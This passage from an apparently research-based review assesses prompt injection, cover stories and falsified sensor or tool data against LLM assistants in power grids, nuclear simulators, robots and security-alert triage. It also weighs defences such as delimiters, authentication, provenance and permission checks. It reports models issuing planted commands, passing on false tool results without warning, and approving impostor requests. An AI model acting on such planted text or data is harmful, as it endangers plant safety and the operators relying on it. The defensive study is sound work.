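| Warning in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second LLM judges the action | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 100% |

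Delimiters helped some models far more than others. With delimiters, Llama 3.1 8B took an unsafe action in 1.25% of the attack scenarios, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so in 48.75%. A prompt that protects one model may therefore not protect its replacement.

The ban on configuration changes stopped most attacks, but it also blocked every approved change. It failed completely in the few scenarios where the attacker wanted the agent to reveal the network's layout, because the agent could still use the tool that read it.

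The last defence is a permission check like the one in the Greek grid assistant. Ordinary software allows a configuration change only if a separate record approves that exact change to that device at that time. The check allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack runs, largely because the test was designed so that no false approval had a matching record and the attacker could not create one. Someone who could write to the approval system could pass the check. The study also scored only the chosen action, so an agent that gave a misleading explanation but chose a harmless tool counted as safe.

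### When removal works better than marking

The success rates for AIOpsShield and for delimiters cannot show which approach is better, because they come from different models, tasks and attacks. The difference in how the two defences work is more informative. AIOpsShield removes fields that outsiders can write in, regardless of their content, so the text in them never reaches the model. Delimiters leave the text in place and rely on the model to disregard it.

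The filter in *Poisoning the Watchtower* also removes text, but it selects that text by its wording. An attacker can avoid the listed phrases, and false claims of authority still corrupted 35% of the filtered summaries. Removing text by its origin is a simple form of provenance tracking and doesn't require guessing which sentences are dangerous.

Replacing visitor-written text with neutral names hinders some jobs more than others. An engineer looking for a misconfigured port can usually do without the text that visitors typed. A security analyst often cannot, because an attempted break-in and the text meant to mislead the model may be in the same field. If software replaced a malicious database command with a neutral name, the assistant would still see that someone had sent a request but could not tell that it was an attack. A separate detector could give the assistant only a category, such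 as "database attack", similar to Jacob and colleagues' restricted answers.

In a power plant, text would be easiest to remove from measurements, since a temperature field only has to hold a number. Removing it from alarm comments and shift notes would do more harm, because a colleague's words may be the best evidence available. Removing text also does not protect against false numbers.

### Results on newer models

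The models in the two main studies were old by the end of 2026, and GPT-4o-mini was never good at judging security alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on alerts with no planted text. GPT-4o-mini judged 75% of the alerts correctly in one collection and 51.4% in another, compared with 98% and 97.1% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Most of the smaller model's mistakes were false alarms, but it also missed 14% of the real attacks in the first collection. Some of its errors in the Watchtower experiments may therefore be due to poor analysis as much as to the planted text.

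The closest tests on models from 2026 use different attacks and scoring, so they are not exact repeats. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models logs and error reports from a cloud system, along with tools for running commands. The planted text contained harmful commands, usually presented as the official remedy for an error. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. Each model faced 32 attacks five times with permission to fix problems and five times with an instruction to only report findings.

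| Model | Issued the planted command when allowed to fix problems | Issued it when told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The two Claude models, both from early 2026, did much better than GPT-4o. Qwen3 Coder Next is just as recent but issued a third of the planted commands, so a newer model is not necessarily safe. Plausible advice also still worked better than direct orders. GPT-4o resisted one blunt attack in all five attempts but obeyed a command that cited an invented company procedure in all five.

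A model can recognise an attack and still issue a dangerous command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of runs and never issued the attacker's exact command, but in 19% of runs it issued some other command that the test classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Some models also issued dangerous commands on harmless logs, Llama 3.3 70B in 44% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Some of those logs described repairs that staff had already completed.

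When told only to report their findings, all the models except Llama almost entirely stopped issuing the planted commands. However, Shah counted only the commands that models issued, not the advice they gave. A model that didn't run a planted command could still have recommended it to the engineer, which Pasquini and colleagues would have counted as a successful attack.

Commercial detectors again missed almost every attack. Microsoft's flagged one of the 32 and Google's flagged none. Both flagged the same text when Shah presented it without the surrounding log, so the format of a log entry was enough to hide it.

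The most recent evidence is from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026), which simulated a large technology company where an LLM decides whether to close a security alert or pass it to an analyst. The prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and the much stronger Gemini 4.

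Direct orders had almost no effect. When Canale placed them in every field the intruder could write to, Flash-Lite closed one alert because of them but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of them and treated the cases that contained them as more suspicious.

Cover stories worked better. Canale had another LLM write an innocent explanation for the intruder's activity, such as routine maintenance. Among cases that the models had kept open without any planted text, the first attempt led Flash-Lite to close 22% of 27 and Gemini 4 to close 17% of 24. Repeated attempts with feedback raised Flash-Lite's figure to 56% but did not raise Gemini 4's. The samples are small, and Gemini 4 sometimes gives different verdicts on identical input, so chance may explain part of its result. Most attempts instead led the models to call the case malicious.

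Instructing a model to treat a field as data offers little protection against a cover story, because analysts would normally consider that kind of data. Canale therefore limited what the model could decide. Software sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. In the full system, 80% of the attacks that the detectors found reached an analyst whatever the model concluded.

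Canale then tried cover stories on seven of the remaining attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert for two of them, but both had also set off another alert that the intruder could not influence. The model's ordinary mistakes did more damage. In a new set of simulations with no planted text, Gemini 4 closed every alert for four of the 23 attacks that depended on its judgement.

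## Experiments with false sensor readings

A false temperature reading only has to look normal, without having to persuade the model as a false explanation in a log would. LLMs often act on false readings, and prompt isolation, format checks and provenance labels do little to prevent this. A reading from an instrument that the attacker cannot alter helps much more, although the evidence for this comes from simulations.

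### Why a plausible number gets through

In the reactor testbed at Texas A&M, the coolant must stay below 80°C. Suppose it has reached 85°C, but an attacker makes the assistant's input show a normal-looking 62°C. In a two-model design, the quarantined model reads the record and returns 62. The record contains no instruction for the isolation to block, and the main model needs the temperature to do its job.

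Structured output validation accepts the answer too, because 62 is a number in the right unit and range. Even a correct number can mislead if it is matched to the wrong item. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reports a correct revenue figure for the wrong shop. Similarly, swapped inlet and outlet temperatures would pass a range check.

Whether provenance tracking helps depends on where the false value entered. In the testbed, a reading travels from a thermocouple to the PLC, then to a server, then to the program that writes the prompt. If the server records the origin, software can reject a value inserted after that point because the value has no valid label. A value falsified in the PLC is already false when the server labels it, so it gets the same label as a true one. Engineers can move the recording point closer to the sensor, but no record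 covers what happens before the instrument takes its measurement.

### What message authentication proves

Industrial protocols can protect the path between devices by authenticating each message. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message's contents, and the receiver checks that the code matches. A match shows that a holder of the key sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. If the protected contents include a time or sequence number, the receiver can also reject an old message that someone sends again.

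MITRE recommends such codes or digital signatures for control protocols. For old controllers that cannot produce them, it suggests an add-on device or an encrypted network tunnel. The protection then begins at the add-on device, so the cable between it and the controller remains exposed.

The testbed's protocol, OPC UA, can sign messages with or without encrypting them. According to *Security reconciliation*, part of the OPC Foundation's official specification, signing alone counters every listed threat, including forged, altered and repeated messages, except eavesdropping and server profiling (gathering details about a server). A plant worried only about false readings therefore does not need encryption. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that many operators interviewed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assumed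 otherwise. CISA's guidance of February 2026, which MeriTalk quotes, warns that many plants still use protocols without basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for over two decades.

Authentication does not show that a reading is true, because the sender signs whatever value it holds. A PLC under an attacker's control can send a false value with a valid signature, and MITRE lists PLCs and safety controllers among the targets of this kind of attack.

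One of MITRE's detection methods has a related gap. It flags reported values that differ from an independent measurement and come from a device whose network address does not match the registered one. False values from the genuine device would meet only the first condition, so a plant that wants to catch a compromised controller must investigate differences between the two measurements even when the address is correct.

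### Checking a reading against other evidence

A physical cross-check tests whether several readings can all be true at once. For example, the water level *h* in a straight-sided tank changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = (*q*ᵢₙ − *q*ₒᵤₜ) / *A*,

where *q*ᵢₙ and *q*ₒᵤₜ are the flows in and out and *A* is the floor area. With 30 litres per second flowing in, 20 flowing out and a floor of 5 m², the level should rise by 12 cm a minute. If the gauge shows no change, at least one reading is wrong or the tank is leaking. The calculation cannot determine which.

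Grid software applies a similar test to all its measurements together, but Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that coordinated false data can pass it. In Xia's simulated grid, the false solar data typically raised the test's score by 0.9, while triggering an alarm would have taken a rise of about 30.

Comparing sensor readings with data that arrive by a separate route is a stronger check. *Spoof Reporting Message* (2020), an earlier version of MITRE's entry, already recommended it. In Xia's grid, the check that worked applied the voltage limit directly to four independent meter readings. When the program only compared those readings with the estimated voltages, it still approved 58% of the unsafe requests, because a false shift could fall within the meters' margin of error.

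With the direct check, more meters gave better protection but blocked more legitimate work:

| Independent meters read | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

Each additional meter increases the chance that a small measurement error will push a reading across the limit. More accurate meters reduce this risk, and it would be lower on an ordinary day, when fewer requests are so close to the limit.

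Cross-checks can also be too slow. Reading the meters on demand takes minutes, which may be acceptable for a planned change but not during a fault. Hatami and colleagues give the extreme case of a protection relay that works in 4-millisecond cycles, too fast for an authentication method that needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal.

Readings that agree may not be independent. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) warns that a shared instrument, a formula that derives one value from another, or a control action can distort two variables together.

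A physical model can also check the numbers that AI agents pass to each other. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a rural grid in which one agent forecasts, another estimates voltages and a third controls batteries and solar output. Their program compares the agents' figures with measurements and a simplified grid model, and corrects unsafe actions. The program kept every voltage within its limits on the test days, although simpler detectors with the same correction step came close.

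The program treats the measurements as genuine, so its results do not show how it would perform on falsified ones. It also missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with each other. The values in such messages are physically possible but describe an earlier moment, so checking timestamps would be more useful than checking the physics.

### How models respond to wrong numbers

Tests on general tasks suggest that models often fail to notice a false value that no outside check has caught. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models arithmetic problems and altered the results that the models' calculation tool returned, changing each by up to a factor of two and reversing the sign of about half. On average, the models gave the false result as their answer 35.5% of the time, with individual models ranging from 4.9% to 60.4%. The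 average was still 33.5% on problems that the same models had solved correctly without the tool.

Some models produced reasoning that cast doubt on the tool's result, or even contained the correct value, and then gave the user the false one without a warning. Instructing the models to verify results reduced the problem, with little loss of accuracy when the tool was right. Verification helps less in a control room, because a model can redo a multiplication but cannot work out the pressure in a pipe without a measurement.

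Tao and Yin tested whether agents use correct evidence when they have access to it. They altered what a data-analysis tool returned but left the original tables intact, so an agent could look up the true values. Across 118 tasks and three agent designs, success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. A simple retry helped when only the first result was false. When the tool kept returning false results, some agents checked the answer and still adopted the wrong one.

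A model may also be unaffected by a false reading because it ignores readings altogether. In the experiments in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), the sensors were always right, but readings in numerical form had almost no effect on the models' decisions, which followed the user instead. Such a model would not be misled by a false temperature reading, but it would also ignore a true one, so tests of false readings need matching cases in which the reading is correct and the model should act on it.

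### A robot that saw obstacles

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested false range-sensor data on the control software of a simulated wheeled robot. The sensor normally measures distances in all directions. An ordinary program condenses these into a short description of which directions are clear and adds it to the LLM's standing instructions. The LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then decides whether to drive forward, turn or stop. The parts communicate through ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, which Dorzhiev ran without its optional authentication.

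Dorzhiev sent three patterns of false distances through this channel, 30 times each. The LLM gave the command the attacker wanted in all 90 runs, turning or stopping for obstacles that did not exist. The model ran on its most predictable setting, so repeating a pattern added little information, and the 90 runs are closer to three observations.

Turning away from a reported obstacle is the right response if the report is true, so Dorzhiev concludes from the result that the controller did not check for consistency. The model also misjudged one pattern, stopping even though the data showed a clear path ahead and obstacles in the other directions.

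The study's filter against injected text blocked all the known attacks on the robot's text input. But it never inspected the range data, so it offered no protection against false readings. Dorzhiev expects authenticated messages to keep out false data from unauthorised programs, but did not test this.

An attacker with the same access could command the wheels directly, but false sensor readings are harder to detect afterwards because the log shows a robot responding sensibly to obstacles. A monitor that looks only for strange commands would miss the attack.

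### Controller settings that pass a safety check

Harmful numbers can also travel from the AI system to the equipment. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Stable but Unsafe*, consider an AI agent that adjusts a controller's gains while the system is running. Gains determine how strongly the controller reacts when the system departs from its target. If *x*ₖ is the departure at step *k*, then, without disturbances,

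*x*ₖ₊₁ = (*A* − *BK*) *x*ₖ,

where *K* contains the gains, and *A* and *B* describe the equipment. The system is stable if every departure eventually dies away. This happens when the spectral radius of *A* − *BK*, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1.

That makes the spectral radius an obvious thing to check before accepting new gains. But it does not limit how far a departure can grow before it dies away. The researchers measure this growth as

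Γ = max over *k* of ‖(*A* − *BK*)ᵏ‖.

In one simulation of a vehicle's steering, manipulated gains had a spectral radius of 0.908 and passed the check, but Γ rose from about 3 to 244, with the peak one second after the change. In a real vehicle, a disturbance of that size could exceed the limits of the steering or carry the vehicle out of its lane. In another simulation, the gains drifted slowly and the system became unstable after 138 seconds. The check would have accepted every update until then.

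A monitor that compares sensor readings with predicted ones would miss both attacks in this design. The prediction uses the same control commands as the vehicle, so the difference between predicted and actual readings contains no information about the gains.

Authentication would stop an attacker from replacing the gains on their way to the controller, but it would not help if the attacker had manipulated the agent, because the harmful gains would carry a valid signature. Eslami and Yu therefore propose checking what the gains would do, by limiting Γ and monitoring how close the system is to instability. They did not test this consequence check. Their simulations contained no LLM, so they show the harm that bad settings could cause but not how easily an attacker could get an agent to produce them.

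### What carries over to a supervised plant

The success rate for the robot is weak evidence of how often a plant operator would be misled. The robot had one source of information about obstacles, and nobody reviewed the model's commands before the robot carried them out. A plant usually has several instruments, separate safety interlocks and staff who can phone a colleague near the equipment. A small robot can also often stop safely, whereas stopping a cooling pump may be unsafe.

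False data could reach Lim and colleagues' assistant by the same route, because it also receives text that ordinary software has written from sensor values. A filter that searches for suspicious language would not detect a false temperature.

The steering result applies most directly to assistants that can change controller settings. It also matters for advisory assistants if operators enter the recommended settings by hand, because a person checking only for stability would make the same mistake. The size of the disturbance is specific to one simplified vehicle model and does not apply to a boiler or a turbine.

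Direct tests of operator assistants on false readings are rare. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024) gave an early description of the threat, in which an attacker alters legitimate data on its way to an LLM. In the closest test, Xia's experiment, three Claude models broke no voltage limits when given the false data alone. Their tools labelled each result with its origin. A simple program that treated the same false data as correct carried out every unsafe request.

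The models read the independent meters in at least 89% of cases, but they were also cautious when requests were safe and the data accurate, releasing only 68% to 76% of the solar output requested. The simple program combined with Xia's meter-based check released 96%.

In a follow-up, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the meter-based check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce the number of violations, because almost all the remaining ones came from actions that the check had approved. Most of these involved errors in the grid's records, which also affected the check.

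These results probably reflect favourable conditions for the models. Xia's tools pointed the models to independent meters that many control rooms may lack, and the attacker did not adapt to their behaviour. The experiment also had no human operator. No published study appears to have measured whether operators notice false readings more or less often when an LLM assistant has already interpreted the readings.

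## Attack sessions in a simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench*, published in June 2026, resembles a working control room more closely than tests of single decisions do. A team of LLM agents runs a simulated nuclear plant while an attacker sends the team a series of messages, and the attacker succeeds only if the plant loses a critical safety function. A stack of added defences reduced these losses for one model and appeared to increase them slightly for another. The researchers conclude that such defences cannot be certified separately from the model they protect. However, part of the difference between the models may be due to chance, and the study's design cannot show which defences helped.

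### The plant, the team and the attacker

The simulator describes a pressurised-water reactor in text and numbers. It tracks 14 quantities, such as coolant pressure and reactor power, and updates them by fixed rules at every time step. It uses the plant's condition to work out the state of six critical safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, carrying that heat away, keeping the coolant circuit intact, keeping the containment intact, and controlling radioactivity. Each function is intact, degraded or lost. The session ends as soon as one is lost, so no LLM has to judge whether harm occurred.

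Five agents with different roles operate the plant, and one model plays all five. In half of the conditions, the same model also acts as a safety advisor. Sessions start in one of two states. In the steady state, the plant runs at full power with no fault. In the leak state, the reactor starts to lose coolant after 30 time steps. The team should then follow an emergency procedure and authorise safety injection, which replaces the lost water.

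The attacker had four message channels and up to ten turns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model from 2026, wrote the messages. It used four strategies: impersonating someone in authority, escalating gradually, claiming urgency, and trying to extract the agents' instructions. None of these works by falsifying a measurement, so the results provide little evidence about spoofed telemetry.

### The layers around the operators

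The full stack has nine layers. One admits an incoming message only if its signature is on an approved list. This simple form of provenance tracking controls whether a message gets in but, unlike an integrity label, does not follow the message's influence on later decisions. Another layer, a form of output validation, requires the team to cite a procedure for an action. A citation can name a real procedure that does not apply, and one group of attacks is meant to exploit this.

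Other layers restrict who may request which class of action, require a second approval for high-impact actions, and give the safety advisor an independent veto. The rest require disclosure when someone claims urgency, limit how many messages each sender can submit, and lock the procedures and the most important safety systems against tampering.

A fixed classifier assigns every proposed action one of seven labels before any of these layers examines it. The label depends on the type of action, whether the target system is important to safety, and whether the plant is in normal, abnormal or emergency mode. Six labels set the level of authority the action needs, and the seventh forbids it. For example, a minor adjustment to a safety system needs level 2 authority in normal operation and level 4 in an emergency, while bypassing a safety system is always forbidden. The agents cannot label their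 own actions, and describing a drastic action as routine doesn't change its label, because the classifier doesn't use the wording of the request.

The "no guardrail" condition still includes the classifier and a program that stands in for a human approver. Comparing it with the full stack therefore shows what nine layers add to a plant that already has a permission check. Even if those layers added nothing, output validation could still be useful. None of the layers isolates untrusted text from instructions or calculates what an action would do to the plant, although a simulator with fixed rules could have tried each action on a copy first.

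### Recorded attacks against four models

The researchers report two sets of results, obtained by different methods and with very different rates. For one set, they replayed the messages from 149 recorded attack sessions, in their original order, to teams run by four models.

| Model | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function | Of these, sessions that defeated no other model |
|---|---|---|
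| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 |

Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. The researchers infer that the models' vulnerabilities are almost separate. The models clearly did not share one set of fatal attacks, but unrelated failures would produce much the same pattern. If model *i* fails in a share *p*ᵢ of the sessions, independently of the others, the expected number of sessions that defeat at least one model is

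149 × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)] ≈ 55.

The expected number that defeat all four is about 0.02. The observed counts, 50 and 0, are close to these values. Each model ran each session only once. A hosted model can respond differently to the same messages on another day, so only repeated runs could distinguish a lasting weakness from a chance failure.

The researchers suggest that a panel of all four models, each with a veto, would have reduced losses on these sessions to zero. They acknowledge that this is an upper bound. A model that survived a session may never have faced the action that ruined another model's plant, so we can't tell whether it would have vetoed that action. The panel would probably also refuse more actions that the plant needs. During a leak, one model's veto could delay the safety injection.

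The rates of around 10% may understate the danger. The recorded messages could not react to what each team did, so the attacks were static, although the paper's abstract calls them adaptive. The choice of sessions probably lowered the rates too. The researchers kept only sessions with at least three attacker messages, which excluded any attack that had originally succeeded with its first or second message. Yet they report that almost all losses occurred within the first three turns.

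### Two models in eight conditions

The other set of results comes from running GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in every combination of starting state, advisor and stack, with 72 sessions for each combination. The plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of GPT's sessions and 37.5% of Claude's, although Claude had the lowest rate in the replay. The attacker generated new messages for each model in these runs, so the gap partly reflects the attacker's luck.

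| Starting state | Safety advisor | GPT, no guardrail | GPT, full stack | Claude, no guardrail | Claude, full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | No | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Steady | Yes | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Leak | No | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Leak | Yes | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Average | | 27.1% | 20.2% | 36.4% | 38.5% |

On average, the stack reduced GPT's losses by 6.9 percentage points and increased Claude's by 2.1. GPT's losses fell in three of the four rows but rose in the leak state without the advisor. The paper's text reports a fall of 11.1 points for that row, but its table shows that fall in the leak state with the advisor. Claude's losses fell in one row, rose in two and did not change in the other.

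GPT lost 1 of 72 sessions (1.4%) and Claude lost 31 of 72 (43.1%), in one condition at a single random seed. The researchers want repeated runs before anyone relies on the size of the gap. They also describe the attacks as identical for both models in one place, and as newly generated for each model in another. Without this condition, the stack's average benefit to GPT shrinks to 3.7 points, and its average harm to Claude becomes a benefit of 0.4 points.

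If the sessions are treated as independent, the rough 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10 for Claude, and from a fall of 14 points to almost no change for GPT. The data are therefore compatible with a stack that helps both models a little, but they rule out the large, dependable benefit for Claude that a plant operator would want from nine layers of defence.

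The replay results for the four models do not settle the matter. Gemma had losses in 7 of 73 sessions with the stack and 11 of 76 without it, while Qwen had losses in 10 of 73 with it and 7 of 76 without it. These counts, calculated from the results for each condition, are small, and the sessions with the stack contained different attacks from those without it. The replay also has no sessions from the condition that produced the 1.4% and 43.1% figures.

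### Loose prose and a compliant advisor

The researchers suggest that the stack did so little for Claude because Claude expressed more of its harmful turns as loose prose, which the classifier did not recognise. Most of the layers respond only to output that has been classified, such as an action request, a procedure citation or an escalation, so they would have had nothing to check in those turns. The researchers call this mechanism "plausible" but did not test it.

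If they are right, the stack's checks missed the harmful text because it was too badly formed for them to detect. That would be the opposite of the weakness in Rafy's grid tests, where every unsafe command was well formed and passed the format check. The stack's weakness would be simple to fix, because software can refuse to act on anything outside the required format.

The explanation has two gaps, though. The classifier was on in both conditions, so prose that escaped it would have done so with or without the stack. Such prose could explain why the added layers did not help Claude, but not why its losses would rise. It is also unclear how prose harms a simulated plant. In the leak state, a team that talks instead of acting might lose a safety function through delay. In the steady state, nothing goes wrong by itself, so a loss within the session normally requires an action, which the prose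 would have to bring about, perhaps by persuading another agent. The researchers could test their explanation by counting how many harmful turns each model wrote as prose, or by rerunning Claude with a compulsory format.

The safety advisor is a second possible explanation. In the session logs, the researchers found that Claude approved many requests from impostors when it played the advisor, whereas GPT vetoed them. This fits the steady-state results with the full stack, where adding the advisor cut GPT's losses from 20.8% to 1.4% and raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the other three comparisons, however, Claude's losses fell with an advisor, and in one of them GPT's rose from 23.6% to 40.3%. Averaged over all four comparisons, the advisor reduced each model's losses by about three percentage points. The two models may have played the role differently, but the advisor did not generally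 increase Claude's losses.

An advisor that runs on the same model as the operators may well accept the same impostor's messages as genuine. The study did not test an advisor from a different model family, which would add model diversity with less compute than a panel of four.

### The share due to provenance and validation

The experiment switched the whole stack on or off, so the effect of the signature check can't be separated from that of the procedure citation. The results for particular attack goals give only a hint. When the attacker impersonated the plant manager, Claude's plant lost a safety function in 50% of sessions across all conditions. About half of these impersonation sessions would have had the signature check. If the check had stopped every attack, all the sessions without it would have had to end in a loss to produce that 50%. Claude's highest loss rate in any condition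 without the stack was 40.8%, so the stack probably let many of these messages do harm.

The classifier's effect is just as hard to isolate, because it was on in every condition. It is designed to block the suppression of certain alarms, yet sessions in which the attacker aimed to suppress them still ended in a loss 17.2% of the time for GPT and 42.2% for Claude. If the classifier worked as described, the plant must have failed in some other way, so the attacker's messages can disrupt the team enough to endanger the plant even when the classifier blocks the attacker's stated goal.

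The researchers drew the paper's dataset from the runs in the grid, where the stack was either fully on or fully off, so no two sessions differ by only one layer. The paper lists 128 of these sessions in a part of the dataset named after guardrail ablation, which normally means removing layers to see what each contributes. The records include the layers' decisions at each turn, which could show which layer blocked which message. But messages pass through the layers in a fixed order, starting with the signature check, so a block by an early layer could hide what a later one would have done. The researchers also removed sessions that consisted of a single guardrail block, which might have been the clearest examples of a layer working.

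The abstract of *NRT-Bench* announces the release of the attack data, but the paper's Hugging Face page listed no dataset in July 2026, and no public copy appears to exist. A useful follow-up would run the same attacks with one layer removed at a time and count the legitimate actions each layer blocks, since the published results measure only losses.

### Other defences tested on several models

Evidence from other settings supports the general point that one model's results do not transfer to another, but it offers weaker support for the reversal from help to harm.

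Several teams have tested marking untrusted text on more than one model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on agents that work through a command line, wrapping each thing the agent read in delimiters that named its source. On a set of tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded there, the average attack success rate fell by 32.5 percentage points from 58.2%, and it fell for all five models. The loss of utility varied much more between models. Gemma 3 12B lost 18.3 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 3.6.

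*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found much smaller effects from Spotlighting against attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. The attack success rate fell from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.6% to 18.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, but barely changed for DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5. The kind of attack seems to matter at least as much as the model.

The effect of warnings in the prompt also varies by model. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), models had to report the result of a separate solving program while injected text tried to change the answer. A hardened prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 14%. The rate fell from 28% to 1% for Qwen, but was still 26% for gpt-oss and 24% for Llama. All five models improved, but a company that tested only Qwen would have overestimated how well the warning protected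 the others.

When Nguyen and colleagues rewrote untrusted text before the agent read it, attacks succeeded less often on average but slightly more often against GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B, by 2.5 and 4.9 points respectively. These increases are about the same size as Claude's in the nuclear simulator and may also be due to chance.

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a prompt defence cut the rate at which GPT-4.1-mini carried out the attack from 100% to 1%. In later measurements, the same model did not carry out the attack even without the defence. The researchers could not determine whether this was because the provider had changed the model. A plant that relies on a hosted model would need to repeat its tests over time.

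Attack success also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own simple framework and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some decline was inevitable because they had selected attacks that had already worked, but the drop is a further reason not to treat success rates from a replay in one simulator as estimates for a real control room.

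### Approval by a program and by people

Human approval is usually the last safeguard before a control decision, but no human took part in the nuclear simulation, and the approver was a program that followed fixed rules. Some attacks aimed to get past this program. In the eight-condition runs, these sessions ended in a loss 37.5% of the time for GPT and 49.2% for Claude. In the replay, 3 of 14 such sessions ended in a loss for each model. Unlike a human approver, the program applied its rules consistently and did not tire, but it could not become suspicious or phone the plant manager to check whether a message was genuine.

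Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review actions proposed by an office assistant, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one example, the user allows the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text leads the assistant to copy the full invoice records into a file, and the assistant then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

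Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the action's combined effect linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

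With the plainest display, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them the facts accounted for most of the improvement. Organising those facts around the effect of the action seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the ordinary log, but this difference could be chance (the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). When the danger depended on several linked steps, these two displays each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

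The last display takes its facts from provenance tracking and not from the assistant's own account, which an attacker may have influenced.

Hossain and colleagues also let the software block actions by itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of attacked runs in which an unsafe action took effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. When the record of events was incomplete, the software detected fewer violations and blocked many more legitimate tasks. A control room that connects old equipment to new software may well have an incomplete record.

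These percentages do not predict how plant operators would behave. The volunteers were recruited on social media, received no pay and had no equipment to run. Operators have training and a better sense of what is normal, which should help them. But half of the volunteers' requests were malicious, whereas almost every request in a real plant would be genuine, so the careless approval that Willison predicted would be more likely there.

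## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Many published attack success rates come from attacks written before the defence existed. When researchers let the attacker revise the attack to beat a particular defence, most defences that rely on a model's judgement failed. Checks run by ordinary software outside the model have held up better so far, but the published attacks on them were weaker. These checks also often keep an assistant from finishing open-ended work.

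### What a fixed list of attacks measures

Suppose attack *a* succeeds against a defence with probability *r*(*a*). A test on a fixed list of attacks reports the average of *r*(*a*) over the list. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the relevant number is the largest *r*(*a*) the attacker can find. The average over a public list cannot exceed this number and can be far below it, because designers often know the list or train their defence on similar attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

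The low rate may also have little to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Any defence added to that model would therefore have looked nearly perfect. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) think developers have probably trained many newer models on this widely used attack.

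Designers who attack their own defence may still miss its weaknesses. Ma and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which researchers broke thirteen defences for image classifiers, all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked twelve published defences. Most target prompt injection, and a few target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. For each defence, the team chose an automated method that seemed likely to work and that revised its attacks based on the results. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

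| Defence against injection | What it relies on | Success of adaptive attacks |
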